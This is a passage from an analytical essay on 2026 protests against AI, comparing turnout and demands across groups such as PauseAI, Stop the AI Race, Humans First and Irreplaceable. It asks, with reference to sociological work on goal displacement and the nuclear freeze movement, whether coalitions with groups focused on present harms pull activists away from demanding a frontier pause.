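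The technology founder who wrote about the British message trial on LessWrong put the London turnout at about 300. That figure does not measure how many of Pull the Plug's supporters began to favor a pause, or how many of PauseAI's took up present harms as a cause. Pull the Plug did not include a pause in its later appeal for its own December march, so it does not seem to have changed its main demand after marching with PauseAI.

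### A single demand in San Francisco

The march to Stop the AI Race on 11 July 2026 went from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, a post that urged AI company employees to attend, said the expected marchers included nurses, artists and climate advocates. It predicted that some people would come because of child suicides or data centers' water use. Unlike the protest in London, the march had one central demand, a conditional pause.

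Under one reading of that demand, the pause would begin only when the last major company signed, so the first to sign would not have to stop anything or fall behind its rivals. This makes the promise easy to give, but a single refusal could prevent the pause from starting.

The post argued that employees, unlike the other marchers, could tell the public that they build frontier models and want their employer to slow down. A nurse, by contrast, can describe what software does on her ward. The post also warned employees that they would probably hear chants they disliked, including calls for them to quit their jobs.

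A comment on the post described a survey of 25 marchers, about 12.5% of the total. That implies a crowd of around 200, though the percentage itself depends on an estimate of the crowd's size. The number promised in the post was "hundreds of people", so the turnout was at the low end.

In September, a Stop the AI Race rally at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, drew about two dozen people.

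### Humans First and a data center in New Jersey

Humans First began among people worried about advanced AI and then looked for supporters with other grievances. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the group to talks in 2025 between Joe Allen, a conservative writer, and leaders of the Center for AI Safety, an AI research and policy nonprofit. Allen did not share their expectation of catastrophe, but he thought their warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement.

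Two of the center's staff incorporated the organization in January 2026, and the center lent it money. It launched in March as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. Alex McCoy, who had argued that the protests that mattered were those about jobs, children and data centers, led the left wing. The right wing's leader was Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement who had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

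The two wings stayed together for only about a month. In April, Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair, and the left wing began to form a separate group. Kremer explained that her supporters and the left's would disagree about Donald Trump, and that people in a movement have to trust each other. Conservative critics had also attacked the group's funding and its links to effective altruism, a philosophy of finding the most effective ways to do good that some of them consider left-wing. Allen left because he wanted a nonpartisan group, and McCoy later left too.

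The new Humans First turned its attention to data centers and called a "National Day of Protest" for 18 July. It advertised the day on social media and invited local groups to sign up. In Union County, New Jersey, residents were already fighting a data center planned by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. One of them, Renee Spaziani, helped organize a protest there after seeing an advertisement on Facebook.

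Some progressives emailed Spaziani before the protest because they feared that Humans First supported things they opposed, such as the immigration agency ICE. She dismissed their concerns, but on the day of the protest she learned from journalists that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer.

The reporter saw more than 30 protesters, who marched to the site through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. Those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name and the progressives' emails. The article concluded that Humans First was "a vehicle for their activism, not the cause".

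The residents wanted to stop data center development, and they could use a national day of protest to get attention without accepting its organizers' other beliefs. Kremer made a broader case for AI safety to members of Congress that same month, but there is no sign that the marchers in New Jersey were asking for a pause in frontier AI development.

Humans First grew out of concern about advanced AI and then took up opposition to data centers, which is also the reverse of the hypothesis that data center opponents would come to worry about advanced AI. It planned to train local organizers and run an anti-data center bus tour in September, which could give it more chances to explain its wider aims.

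Humans First's finances may make some local partners wary. Kremer said in the summer that the group had not repaid its loan from the Center for AI Safety, and she would not say how much it was. The center's past donors include Coefficient Giving, a foundation rooted in effective altruism that is also the main funder of Transformer. Opponents call Humans First astroturf, meaning that wealthy backers have disguised it as a grassroots movement. The New Jersey protest does not fit that description well, since the residents had started their campaign without Humans First.

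### What "freeze" meant on 20 October

The National Walkout to Freeze AI is the closest thing yet to a test of whether groups built on present harms will endorse a halt. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind it, published the demand "Freeze AI Now" and collected signatures for it. The words are clear enough to put on a placard, but the organizer and the press described the aim in several ways:

- KQED reported that activists wanted a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails.
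- Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described a "national freeze" and more public participation in decisions about AI.
- News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) mentioned new restrictions, guardrails and stronger regulation.
- Irreplaceable has a general platform of "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and defines the last as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks.
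- The organization's careers page refers to preventing superintelligence that poses such risks.

These policies differ in scope. A freeze on all AI development would go further than PauseAI's proposal, since it could stop a hospital from building a small model to read X-rays. A ban on systems that pose existential risks would be much looser, because companies could keep training more capable models until somebody showed that one was dangerous. A frontier pause lies between the two. None of the five descriptions includes a threshold for covered models or a test for when development could resume.

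The vagueness of the word "freeze" probably helped Irreplaceable recruit partners. A student who wants stricter rules on AI in the classroom and a campaigner who wants to stop the next training run can both walk out for a "freeze". The vagueness also makes their agreement weaker evidence of support for a frontier pause than a shared endorsement of a specific law would be.

Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought about a million people to New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. That movement asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A "national" freeze on AI would cover only one country, whereas PauseAI wants a global pause.

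Irreplaceable also credits the 1982 protest with getting Washington and Moscow to step back from the brink. They did not sign their treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles until 1987, after the Soviet Union had changed leaders. The protest may have contributed, but the sequence of events does not show how much.

### Who supported the walkout, and who came

The walkout had 18 partners at first and 22 in a later list. Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, were among the few that work mainly on AI. Most of the others were progressive, youth or environmental organizations, including the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group) and Public Citizen (a consumer advocacy group). The nurses' union had fought AI in hospitals, and Food & Water Watch had fought data centers in towns. Irreplaceable asks the public for donations through ActBlue,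 a fundraising platform that Democratic campaigns use, but small donations are weak evidence of who paid for its launch.

The appeal featured extinction risk prominently. The walkout page quoted warnings about more advanced AI that five current or former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and two Democratic-aligned senators had made between 3 and 14 September. One of them, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the Engagious dial tests, warnings from AI insiders had worked better on liberals than on conservatives, and most of Irreplaceable's partners appeal to liberals.

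The participants often talked about concerns closer to their own lives. News 12 reported that dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City. One student, Ryan Dolinsky, worried that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs. Another, Zoe Marks, complained that people could no longer write a basic essay without AI. A freshman at Fordham University called the technology dangerous and unregulated, which could refer to present or future harms.

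Max Blair, an organizer from Stop the AI Race, spoke to about two dozen people at the walkout outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, where signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". The July march in the same city had a much shorter list of complaints and drew roughly eight times as many people. However, the march was on a Saturday afternoon and the walkout was on a Tuesday, when people with jobs would have found it harder to come.

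Irreplaceable had listed 22 sites before the event, 19 of them campuses, and KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and campuses on the day. The growth in sites suggests that walkouts were easy to copy. There is no reliable national total. San Francisco drew about 24 people. If all 50 sites had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200, slightly more than attended PauseAI's London rally a month later. The real figure could be several times higher, because organizers in Boston alone expected students from seven universities and colleges to gather outside the State House.

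More marches followed on 14 November, with demands ranging from action on data centers to a treaty. People can join such a march for any one of its demands, so even a large turnout would be a poor measure of how many marchers wanted the treaty.

### Comparing the crowds

The table separates the main events of 2026 by what participants asked for and who estimated the turnout. The October walkout has two rows because reporters described individual sites.

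| Protest | Organizers | Main complaint | Frontier pause demanded? | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, February | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | Extinction risk and present harms | By PauseAI UK only | About 300 | Author of a LessWrong post |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Stop the AI Race, with nurses, artists and climate advocates | The race between AI companies | Yes, if all major companies agree | About 200 | Implied by a survey of marchers |
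| Union County, New Jersey, 18 July | Local residents and Humans First | A planned data center | No | More than 30 | Reporter, Transformer |
| Dreamforce, San Francisco, September | Stop the AI Race | The race between AI companies | Yes, if all major companies agree | About two dozen | Unattributed |
| Walkout at OpenAI, San Francisco, 20 October | Irreplaceable and partners | Jobs, data centers, privacy and extinction risk | A "freeze", loosely defined | About two dozen | Reporter, KQED |
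| Walkout at SUNY Purchase, New York, 20 October | Irreplaceable and partners | Jobs and learning | A "freeze", loosely defined | Dozens | Reporter, News 12 |
| Marches of 14 November | Not given | Data centers and other AI issues | A treaty was among the demands | Not given | Not given |

The reporters' counts are all in the dozens, while the two larger figures come from people sympathetic to the cause. The sympathizers were describing marches in large cities, while each reporter was describing one site of a nationwide protest, so the larger figures aren't necessarily exaggerated. None of the figures is an official total from the organizers.

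Having more partner organizations did not reliably bring more people to a protest. The walkout had 22 partners on the later list, more than any of the other protests is known to have had, yet its San Francisco rally drew roughly one protester per partner. An organization with hundreds of thousands of people on its email list can agree to be named as a partner without asking any of them to attend. In the data center fights, by contrast, allies usually joined neighbors who were already active.

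A declaration can attract a broader coalition than a joint protest. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, has support from PauseAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the group Parents RISE! and a conference of Christian leaders. Its supporters therefore span parts of the left and right that Humans First could not keep in one organization. But groups can sign a declaration without agreeing on who will speak at a rally, whose logo goes on the banner or whether their members will come.

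### Groups that went on to support a pause

Food & Water Watch provides the best evidence that a group built on present harms can come to support a pause on frontier AI. It led the call for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, and later started a petition for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Food & Water Watch's *Congress* asks for "a pause on advanced AI until sufficient safety mechanisms are established" and cites scientists who see a greater than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

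This is a clear demand to halt frontier development because of extinction risk, rather than water or electricity use. According to Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules and review processes. It would also ban AI that exceeds human capabilities or that humans cannot control. Together with Sanders's earlier data center moratorium bill, it would restrict both data center construction and AI training.

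Food & Water Watch's decision is evidence of the organization's position, but not necessarily of its supporters' views. National staff can add a bill to a list of petitions without persuading a volunteer in Ohio who joined to protect a river. Sanders also sponsored both bills, which made it easier for a group that had already worked with him on data centers to support his position on superintelligence. Other local groups may have no such connection.

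The Resistbot petition makes the same link for ordinary constituents. It asks members of Congress to support both bills, but its argument starts with electricity costs, water, tax breaks and entry-level jobs. An organization called Action Now created it on 26 October, six days after the walkout. The page showed 86 signatures toward a goal of 100, so combining the demands does not guarantee a large audience.

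The Sunrise Movement made a similar move in 2026. On 10 August, more than 30 students protested at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, and police arrested several of them. Common Dreams (2026) connected the protest with Sunrise. One complaint was that the students' generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water. Ten weeks later, Sunrise was a partner in a walkout to freeze AI. Its young members may have been readier for this than most people who oppose a data center, since they had already joined a movement about a global danger.

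Other groups have come to share some of the pause campaigners' fears but call for something other than a pause. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, responded in September to AI executives' talk of a pause. In the group's *Statement* (2026), director Evan Greer said the public could not trust the executives but should believe their warning that the technology is dangerous. She called for strict regulation to hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and to prevent more of it.

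Irreplaceable's slogan is "Freeze AI Now", but its *Our Plan* allows until 1 January 2030 to win binding federal rules. The plan begins in 2026 with anger over data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children. Labor, consumer, child-safety and climate organizations are due to agree on a shared federal agenda in 2027, when they will have to decide what the freeze would stop. The campaign then aims to make AI an election issue in 2028.

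## Whether coalitions pull activists away from a pause

Most of the organizations behind the October walkout work mainly on issues other than AI, so the agenda they agree on in 2027 may not include a frontier pause. Pause groups would then have to choose between their partners and their original aim. Sociologists have studied goal displacement, in which an organization's original goals give way to others, for more than a century and disagree about what causes it.

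### Why organizations change their aims

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on European socialist parties, Michels argues that members of large organizations lose control of their paid officials. A small union can pick its delegates by lot and let every member inspect the accounts, but a large one has to train and pay people who can negotiate, write letters and understand the law. An official who fears going back to manual labor may also care more about keeping the party safe than about the revolution it promised. Of 141 students at the German socialists' training school in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labor movement or found jobs in it straight afterward, while 40 had to go back to manual labor. On this account, an organization is most likely to abandon its aims when it is large and depends on paid specialists.

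Rules can also take the place of aims. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, gives the example of Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who wanted American citizenship. Officials refused because he had not lived in the country continuously for five years, even though he had been away flying Admiral Byrd over the South Pole on an American expedition. Merton expects officials to act this way where obedience earns them steady promotion and a pension, and where colleagues stick together against outsiders. Volunteers in a pause group have no pension to protect, but a group that recruited partners to win a pause could start to treat a long list of partners as the achievement.

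The sociologist David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which raised money to fight polio. The Salk vaccine of 1955 made most of that work unnecessary, but Sills predicted in 1957 that the foundation would survive, largely because its volunteers had already made it more than a polio charity. The next year it took on birth defects and arthritis. In *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia entry he shared with the anthropologist Michael Banton, Sills calls this goal succession and expects it when an organization succeeds or when events make its aim irrelevant or impossible. Unlike the foundation, which had largely finished its work on polio, a pause group that moved on to data centers now would be leaving its original work undone.

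A new aim does not always save an organization. The Townsend movement wanted monthly government payments for the elderly. After the Depression ended, it turned to recreation and retail sales, and its membership fell sharply. The YMCA put less emphasis on evangelism and more on sport, and it attracted women and non-Protestants. Sills warns that a few cases like these cannot show when such a change will work.

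In a 1966 article, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash put more weight on outside pressure. They expected a group's aims to shift when public feeling shifts and several groups compete for the same supporters. They also expected groups that ask little of their members to change most easily, and groups that require commitment to a particular goal to resist. Researchers later checked nine of the article's claims against two anti-pornography campaigns and found them generally right for small, new groups, which describes most pause groups.

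It can be hard to tell whether a group's aim has changed. If the polio foundation existed to support medical research, it kept its aim and only switched diseases. Likewise, campaigning for safety tests is a new means to the same end if PauseAI exists to prevent extinction, but a new end if it exists to win a frontier pause. Supporters can always choose the broader description afterward, so the fairest check is to compare what a group does now with the demand it first published.

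### What happened to the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement, Irreplaceable's model, is a good historical test because it had a simple demand and an enormous coalition. Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, proposed the freeze in 1980 as a first step toward disarmament, but people could support it without agreeing on the next step. Churches, doctors, unions and town meetings backed it. In autumn 1982, ten states voted on freeze measures and nine approved them, though the measures could not bind the federal government.

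Congress quickly took up the freeze proposal but weakened it. A resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982 left the two governments to decide when and how to freeze. The House passed a non-binding version in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after adding an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month it approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, by 239 votes to 186. At least 82 of the House's 435 members must therefore have voted for both the freeze and the missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

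The campaign then turned to elections and set up a political action committee called Freeze Voter. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, endorsed a freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan. The movement shrank, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

Scholars disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement failed. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) describes how politicians and moderate arms control groups absorbed the movement and blunted its challenge to nuclear policy. The historian Lawrence Wittner considers it much more successful, because he thinks public pressure pushed Reagan into negotiating. The 1987 INF Treaty went further than a freeze in one respect by eliminating a whole class of missiles. Others give more of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, or to Reagan's own horror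 of nuclear war.

The timing gives Wittner some support. Reagan's tone was already more conciliatory in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. But two months earlier a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet officials, and learning of their fear may have influenced Reagan as well.

The two sides are partly judging different things. No nuclear freeze took effect, but arms control did, and it reduced the number of missiles. Partial success may not count in the same way for pause campaigners, because safety tests would have achieved little if companies accepted them and then built an AI that nobody could control.

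The freeze also shows that politicians can co-opt a clear demand. The campaign kept asking for much the same thing, while politicians took credit for supporting a "freeze" and continued to fund new weapons. However, nearly everyone in that coalition was afraid of nuclear war, so the case is better evidence of what Congress and elections can do to a demand than of what happens when allies join for unrelated reasons.

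### Whether a data center ban uses up the credit

Masley fears that politicians will get credit for data center moratoria in a similar way. Voters would think a politician who backed a moratorium had acted on AI, even if it never passed. Rules for frontier models, if someone proposed them later, might then seem like an unnecessary second AI bill. Masley is unsure about this argument and accepts that the public could get both a moratorium and rules for frontier models.

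A few politicians have supported limits on both data centers and AI development. Bernie Sanders proposed the data center moratorium and then the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed safety rules for frontier developers in December 2025, seven months before she halted large data centers in New York. Neither is a good test, because Sanders has unusually strong views about AI and Hochul signed the safety rules first, whereas Masley worries about what happens when moratoria come first. A better test would be whether states that adopt moratoria go on to pass fewer rules for AI models than similar states that do not.

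So far, polls show little sign that the public thinks data center bans are enough. In September 2026, after local moratoria had spread across the country, a large majority of Americans still supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But voters can support standards without caring whether a candidate delivers them, so this polling addresses only part of the argument.

### False claims about water

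Some of the claims that bring people into data center fights are wrong or misleading. Masley cites an influential headline suggesting that a data center's water use had left homes without water, when the story was about the building's construction. He thinks people who warn about advanced AI should not repeat such claims, even to win allies. They are already asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, and a listener who catches them in a false statement about water has good reason to doubt the rest.

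He also expects bad statistics to attract the wrong recruits. People who join because of a claim they never checked may be unwilling to change their minds later, and he thinks AI safety depends on judgment under great uncertainty. He compares this to the 1930s, when a physicist might have foreseen nuclear weapons without knowing how governments would use them. In his view, tricking people into agreement then would have split them into hostile camps that could not adapt once the weapons existed.

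Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation. He gave water use as an example of something the two sides cannot agree on.

This is a good argument against repeating false claims, but a weaker one against alliances. A pause group can join Tucson's residents in opposing secret contracts without endorsing the highest estimate of a data center's water use. Masley himself does not want to shun people who believe the bad statistics, and he knows of no AI safety group that uses such statistics to recruit.

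Correcting an ally also has a drawback. Some supporters of a broad movement think that publicly correcting claims about water makes AI safety people sound as if they think everyone else is stupid. They would first acknowledge what the residents have right, such as the lack of rules on developers, and then correct the figures. That seems workable in a conversation with a neighbor, but harder at a rally where another speaker has just repeated the false claim.

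### The belief that AI is useless

Some critics think AI is dangerous because it is powerful, and others because it works badly and companies use it anyway. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that criticized large language models, is an influential source of the second view. Masley worries that anger about data centers strengthens that view. Someone who thinks a chatbot's answer is a shocking waste of electricity will find it hard to believe that it shows extraordinary ability. He has also met people who refused to try chatbots for environmental reasons, so they never saw how fast the models were improving.

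The Tucson coalition predicted that the AI bubble would burst. Its members might gladly vote for a pause, but they would have no reason to keep fighting for one once the local data center was gone.

This attitude may be more common among activists than among the public. Many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some of them may think employers will replace people with inferior software, but many must believe that AI can do the work. A campaigner who starts with job losses therefore has less to overcome than one who starts with wasted water.

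### Agreement on a vague word

Several people in online discussions about AI safety worry about what they call conflationary alliances, whose members unite around a word that each of them understands differently. "Safety" could mean preventing an AI takeover to one member and removing sexual content from a children's app to another. They can cooperate until a legislator asks what the law should say, and then they find that they want different things.

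This could be dangerous for a small pause group, for a reason that comes from a century-old argument about party leaders. Sills quotes the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who objected that a ruling clique cannot simply prevent an organization's success while everybody else agrees on what success means. Leaders can impose their own definition only if the members disagree. In a coalition for an undefined "freeze", the leaders could choose what counted as success. If the children's app bill passed, they could declare victory, and the pause group would find it hard to say that they had broken a promise.

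One critic argues that the policies that would reduce the danger are drastic, such as an agreement with China to pause frontier AI development, and that politicians will adopt them only if they and the public understand the danger fairly accurately. On this view, talking about present harms takes time away from explaining the danger. The critic would think differently if a good, politically feasible policy already existed and needed only a larger coalition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act may now be close to that, at least in content, which strengthens the case for finding allies who can help pass it.

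Cathy Rogers, the researcher who credited the climate movement's success to its single goal, suggested to Transformer that AI groups could meet regularly until they found a common aim. That would expose disagreements early, but the groups could settle on the aim that the fewest members object to, which is unlikely to be a pause on frontier AI development.

### What allies could add

Supporters of alliances reply that people with different worries about AI often want the same law. Parents and people who fear extinction can both support testing a model before release. Critics of concentrated wealth and critics of superintelligence can both want public control over AI companies. But the overlap is widest for regulation, which a company can obey while it trains a more capable model.

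They also argue that moderate demands have not worked. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. Leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In their view, if even a modest bill fails against the industry's lobbying, pause campaigners give up little by asking for more, but they need far more people behind them. Alex McCoy told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together".

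Other groups have skills as well as members. Unions know how to run a strike vote, and environmental groups know how to fill a hearing with supporters. McCoy repeats an organizers' rule that the people most affected should be at the center of a campaign, because they "are going to fight the hardest". Pause groups have few such people, because nobody has yet suffered the harms these groups fear.

An alliance might also give frightened people something peaceful to do. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had written about extinction risk and posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable when campaigners raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action. One attack is weak evidence, and a broad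 movement might not deter a determined attacker. But the article notes that decades of climate activism did not lead to the violence one might expect if warnings of disaster reliably radicalized people.

The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, a small group started in 2026, shows how a group could gain allies without giving up its demand, in this case a treaty between the United States and China. Its first members included a student effective altruism group, the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The organizers made the treaty a central aim before they looked for allies, so a partner that wants only a data center ban has less reason to join. It is unclear how many of the union members care about the treaty.

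Working with allies can also turn their political opponents against a pause. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause must not become a partisan cause the way climate change did. Most partners in the October walkout were progressive groups. A pause group in such a coalition could keep its demand unchanged and still lose the Republicans it needs to pass a law.

### PauseAI's record from 2023 to 2026

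Goal displacement should be visible in a group's demands, spending, choice of speakers and lobbying. PauseAI is the best pause group to check because it has existed since May 2023 and has published its proposals more than once.

| Sign | What displacement would look like | PauseAI's public record |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | A pause disappears or becomes one item among many | The 2024 and 2025 proposals both asked for a pause, and the British branch kept its own demands at the joint march in 2026 |
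| Spending | More money and staff time go to local bans or present harms | Too little detail to compare years |
| Speakers | Fewer speakers talk about frontier AI | Too few events to show a trend |
| Lobbying | Most letters and meetings concern other laws | One notable campaign on a narrower demand, in 2025 |

PauseAI did change the wording of its demand. In 2025 it dropped GPT-4 as the limit and so accepted whatever companies had already built. This was a substantial concession, but PauseAI made it because time had passed, not to satisfy its allies. The change fits Sills's account, since events had made the original limit almost impossible to achieve.

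The narrower campaign was also PauseAI's own. In June 2025 its British branch protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. About 60 British politicians later signed the group's open letter about this. Google could have satisfied them by publishing a report, without pausing training. But the complaint was still about frontier AI, and the branch made it months before marching with Pull the Plug.

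The little evidence about speakers points the same way. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke at the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026, as did Nate Soares, who cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction risk. According to Transformer, AI-generated coverage of the march showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", but the real marchers were few and their signs were much more esoteric. However, another group organized the march, so it reveals little about whom PauseAI chooses to speak at its own events.

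Humans First, which took up data center protests within six months of incorporating, looks more like a case of displacement. But no local ally pulled it away from a pause. New leaders had brought new priorities, and the group seems to have chosen data centers to find supporters, as Zald and Ash would expect of groups that compete for them.

The record is too short to tell whether coalitions pull groups away from demanding a pause. PauseAI's British branch first marched with Pull the Plug only ten months ago, and earlier movements took years to change. The polio foundation was 20 years old when it took on birth defects, and the freeze campaign merged with SANE about seven years after Forsberg's call.

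The British campaign's rapid growth in September 2026 could make it harder for PauseAI to stay committed to a pause. But most of the newcomers joined after warnings about AI agents and extinction, so they may insist on a pause more firmly than people who joined because of their power bills.
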